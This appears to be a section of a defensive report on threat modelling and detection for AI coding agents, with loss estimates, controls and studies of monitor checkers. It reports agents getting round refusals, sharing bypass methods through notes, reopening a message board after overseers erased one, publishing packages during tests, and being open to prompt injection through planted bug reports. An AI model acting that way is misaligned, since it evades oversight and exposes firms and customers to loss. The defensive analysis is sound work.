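- The criminals make 4 serious attempts a year by hand and succeed in 5 percent, which gives 0.2 incidents a year. With AI agents they make 40 attempts and succeed in 1 percent, which gives 0.4.
- One public package in 50,000 is poisoned, and half of those reach a key. Developers working by hand would install 2,000 packages a year, but the agents install 20,000. The estimate rises from 0.02 incidents to 0.2.
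- The agents read 10,000 bug reports a year. One in 1,000 contains planted instructions, and 1 percent of those work, which gives 0.1 incidents.
- The agents do 60,000 tasks a year. They meet a refusal in one task out of 200 and get round one refusal in 500, which gives 0.6 incidents.
- After a quarter of those 0.6 incidents, the agent leaves a note in the store, and ten others copy the method before anyone notices. That adds 1.5 incidents.

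| Route | Incidents a year, human attackers only | Incidents a year, with AI | Loss per incident | Yearly loss, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed server | 0.2 | 0.4 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer with a grudge | 0.02 | 0.02 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Poisoned package | 0.02 | 0.2 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Planted bug report | Not listed | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent gets round a refusal | Not listed | 0.6 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
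| Agents copy one another | Not listed | 1.5 | $30,000 | $45,000 |

An assessor who considered only human attackers working by hand would miss three of the six rows and estimate the yearly loss at $114,000 instead of $417,000. The missing rows account for $113,000 of the difference. The other $190,000 comes from the exposed server and the poisoned packages, which the assessor would have listed but underestimated, so updating old entries may matter more than adding new ones.

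That conclusion depends heavily on the $30,000 average. Most unauthorised steps by a coding agent would do little damage, but one that broke into a customer's systems could be very expensive. If the average were above about $67,000, the missing rows would matter more than the underestimated ones.

### Choosing controls for the firm

The firm could give each agent a short-lived key that works only on test systems, and require a person to approve any access to the customer database. If these controls prevent 90 percent of the losses from poisoned packages and planted bug reports, they save $135,000 a year.

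The firm could also make agents wait a week before installing a newly published package. Sophos notes that a coding agent shortens the time between a package's publication and its first run inside a company, and no person checks it first. The wait gives other people time to find malicious code. It would have kept out the package that Claude Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's tests, because that package was online for less than an hour. The firm would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

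If the wait alone prevents 80 percent of the losses from poisoned packages, it saves $80,000. But after the firm has limited the keys, only $10,000 of those losses remain, so the wait saves $8,000. Adding the savings from each control separately would overstate what the two achieve together.

To stop agents copying each other, the firm can remove their write access to the package store and have a separate build system publish packages. Each agent should also have its own credentials, so the logs show which one did what. These changes take little effort, but they won't stop all copying. OpenAI's agents started a new message board after the company erased the first, and the firm's agents also share code repositories, which they need to be able to change.

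None of these controls affects the largest row. For the exposed server, the firm needs ordinary precautions, such as taking it off the internet if possible and installing fixes quickly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives much the same advice. As of November 2026, it had responded to many incidents in the United States involving agent-based attack frameworks. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), attackers who use these frameworks still target the same vulnerabilities.

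### Whether anyone can supply the numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, tries to put numbers into such models. It contains nine models, each for a different kind of attack. Each model breaks the attack into ATT&CK steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do.

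To get the estimates, SaferAI showed experts how AI models score on two hacking benchmarks and asked what a given score would mean for each factor. The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates separately and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts. It then combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, as FAIR analysts do. The results show AI helping attackers in all the risk models, though in different ways.

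It is seriously doubtful that experts can know these values, because hardly anyone has observed how often attacks succeed with and without AI, and so experts have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Experts simulated by language models don't remove the problem, since the models learned from what people wrote. Small errors also grow when the estimates are multiplied. If each of four factors is typically wrong by a factor of three, the result is typically wrong by a factor of nine if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 81 if they all go the same way.

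The benchmarks are another weakness. Once the best models score near the maximum, defenders can't tell from the score whether a model barely manages the hardest task or could take over AISI's Zero Energy range.

Still, some of the errors cancel out when estimating how much AI changes the risk. An expert who thinks phishing works three times as often as it does will probably make the same mistake with and without AI, so the ratio between the two estimates may still be about right. Defenders often need this ratio to decide which old estimates to revise first.

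Defenders could also measure some of the numbers instead of asking experts. The software firm can count how many packages its agents install and how often they meet a refusal, though not how many criminals might attack it. It would need a lot of data to estimate how often its agents get round a refusal. If they met 300 refusals in a year and never got round one, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or three incidents a year, which is five times the estimate in the table.

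Anthropic's risk scale uses points instead of probabilities. Guru and colleagues add points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact, whereas traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Because the user intends no harm, multiplying would give a risk of zero and nobody would review the case, while adding still gives the case a score. This method works for sorting alerts and would also work for an AI agent with no hostile motive, but a firm can't use a sum of points to decide whether a $50,000 control is worth buying.

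### Evidence that threat modelling helps

Threat modelling is common but has had few tests. One of the best was at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues trained 25 of its staff in a threat modelling method. Thirty days later, 20 of them were using it regularly. Within 120 days, defences they designed with it had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts.

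These are real benefits, but the study had no comparison group. The same staff might have thought of some of the defences without the training, and the training may have helped only by giving them time to think about security. The study is also from 2018, so it cannot show how well the method works for AI agents.

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE in 2015 with 57 computer science students. The students listed few incorrect threats but missed many real ones. Experienced assessors would presumably do better on a familiar system, but many of them are beginners with AI agents.

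Defenders work from lists of known threats to AI agents, but Baek and colleagues found that researchers have properly tested only some of these threats. They also found that threats which involve many agents or develop over a long time have been tested less than others. There is therefore least evidence for entries like the software firm's last row, in which agents copy each other.

The case for threat modelling rests on modest evidence and the argument that people prepare better for threats they have thought about. OpenAI's experience supports this argument, because the early signs in its tests didn't fit its usual incident categories. A threat model that included agents cooperating without permission would have given staff a category for those signs, though they might still have let the test continue.

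### Whether existing detection rules catch AI agents

Security companies mostly say that existing defences work against attackers who use AI. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) argue that these attackers behave like others after a break-in, and that existing network and identity monitoring is built to catch that behaviour. They work for Vectra AI, which sells such monitoring, but they also acknowledge that attackers mostly use AI on their own machines, where the victim can't see it. Anthropic's data are consistent with this. Of the 832 accounts, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement. But the data end in March 2026, before most of the year's well-known agent-run intrusions.

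Elastic matched each stage of the Hugging Face break-in to detection rules in its own products. One rule raises an alert when a program that should only process data starts a command line. The attack techniques were conventional enough that such rules could plausibly detect them. But Elastic chose the rules after Hugging Face had published what happened, and its demonstration of the attack used mock data. Elastic does not claim that the rules cover everything the agents tried, or that they would catch agents built to evade them. The exercise shows that suitable rules exist, but not whether they would have stopped the attack or how many false alarms they would have raised on Hugging Face's systems that week.

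Counting rules is a poor way to measure detection coverage. Many organisations map their rules to ATT&CK techniques and treat the share of techniques with at least one rule as their coverage. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that such a map does not show how deep or how good the coverage is. In a second study, it used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and found that high coverage on the map could hide gaps in detection.

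The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) judges a detection rule by its robustness, meaning how hard it is for an attacker to avoid, and its precision, meaning how rarely it reacts to harmless activity. The two often conflict. A rule that looks for one particular file is precise, but an attacker can avoid it by changing the file. Reacting whenever a program reads a password store makes a rule robust but imprecise, because legitimate programs often read passwords too.

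AI agents make this conflict worse. Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use agent frameworks trade stealth for speed, and CISA accordingly advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity. This suits a hospital with no agents of its own, but the software firm's 40 coding agents produce bursts every day, so a much larger share of its alerts would be false alarms. Elastic's answer is not to trust everything an approved agent does, and to keep alerting on a few outcomes, such as an approved agent collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination.

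Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent, such as repeating a command that has already worked or following a skilled exploit with a pointless command. It recommends that investigators use these signs as background, not as a reason to block anything.

Defenders can also have a second model check each action against the agent's task. In Ge's tests, five language models used this way stopped 93.0 to 98.5 percent of malicious tool calls that came from prompt injection or poisoned knowledge. Malicious plug-ins were harder to catch. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones did not adapt to the checker.

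The bigger difficulty is that attacks are rare. Ge calculates that if one call in 100 is malicious, only 22.7 percent of the calls blocked by the best locally run checker would be attacks. At the software firm, the share of malicious calls would be far lower. If it were one in 10,000, and the firm used a pair of checkers that caught 92 percent of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.9 percent of harmless calls (about the best result Ge reports for a pair), only about one blocked call in 200 would be an attack. Staff who review the blocked calls will soon start approving them without looking.

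According to Elastic, Hugging Face took a different approach and first noticed the intrusion through a language model that connected weak signals from across its security logs. No single signal had to be conclusive, which eases the problem of false alarms. But enough signals take time to build up, and the agents went from their first foothold to administrator access in less than 13 hours.

CISA therefore advises organisations to decide in advance who may take which emergency measures, and to practise them. For the software firm, the most useful measure is probably to cancel all the coding agents' keys at once. A false alarm would lose the developers a few hours of work, which is a small loss if the firm has agreed to it beforehand. The firm should also send its logs to a separate system that the agents can't write to. Ge found that OpenClaw, one of the platforms used in the attack on Taiwan,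 keeps its logs in a folder where a compromised agent could change or delete them.
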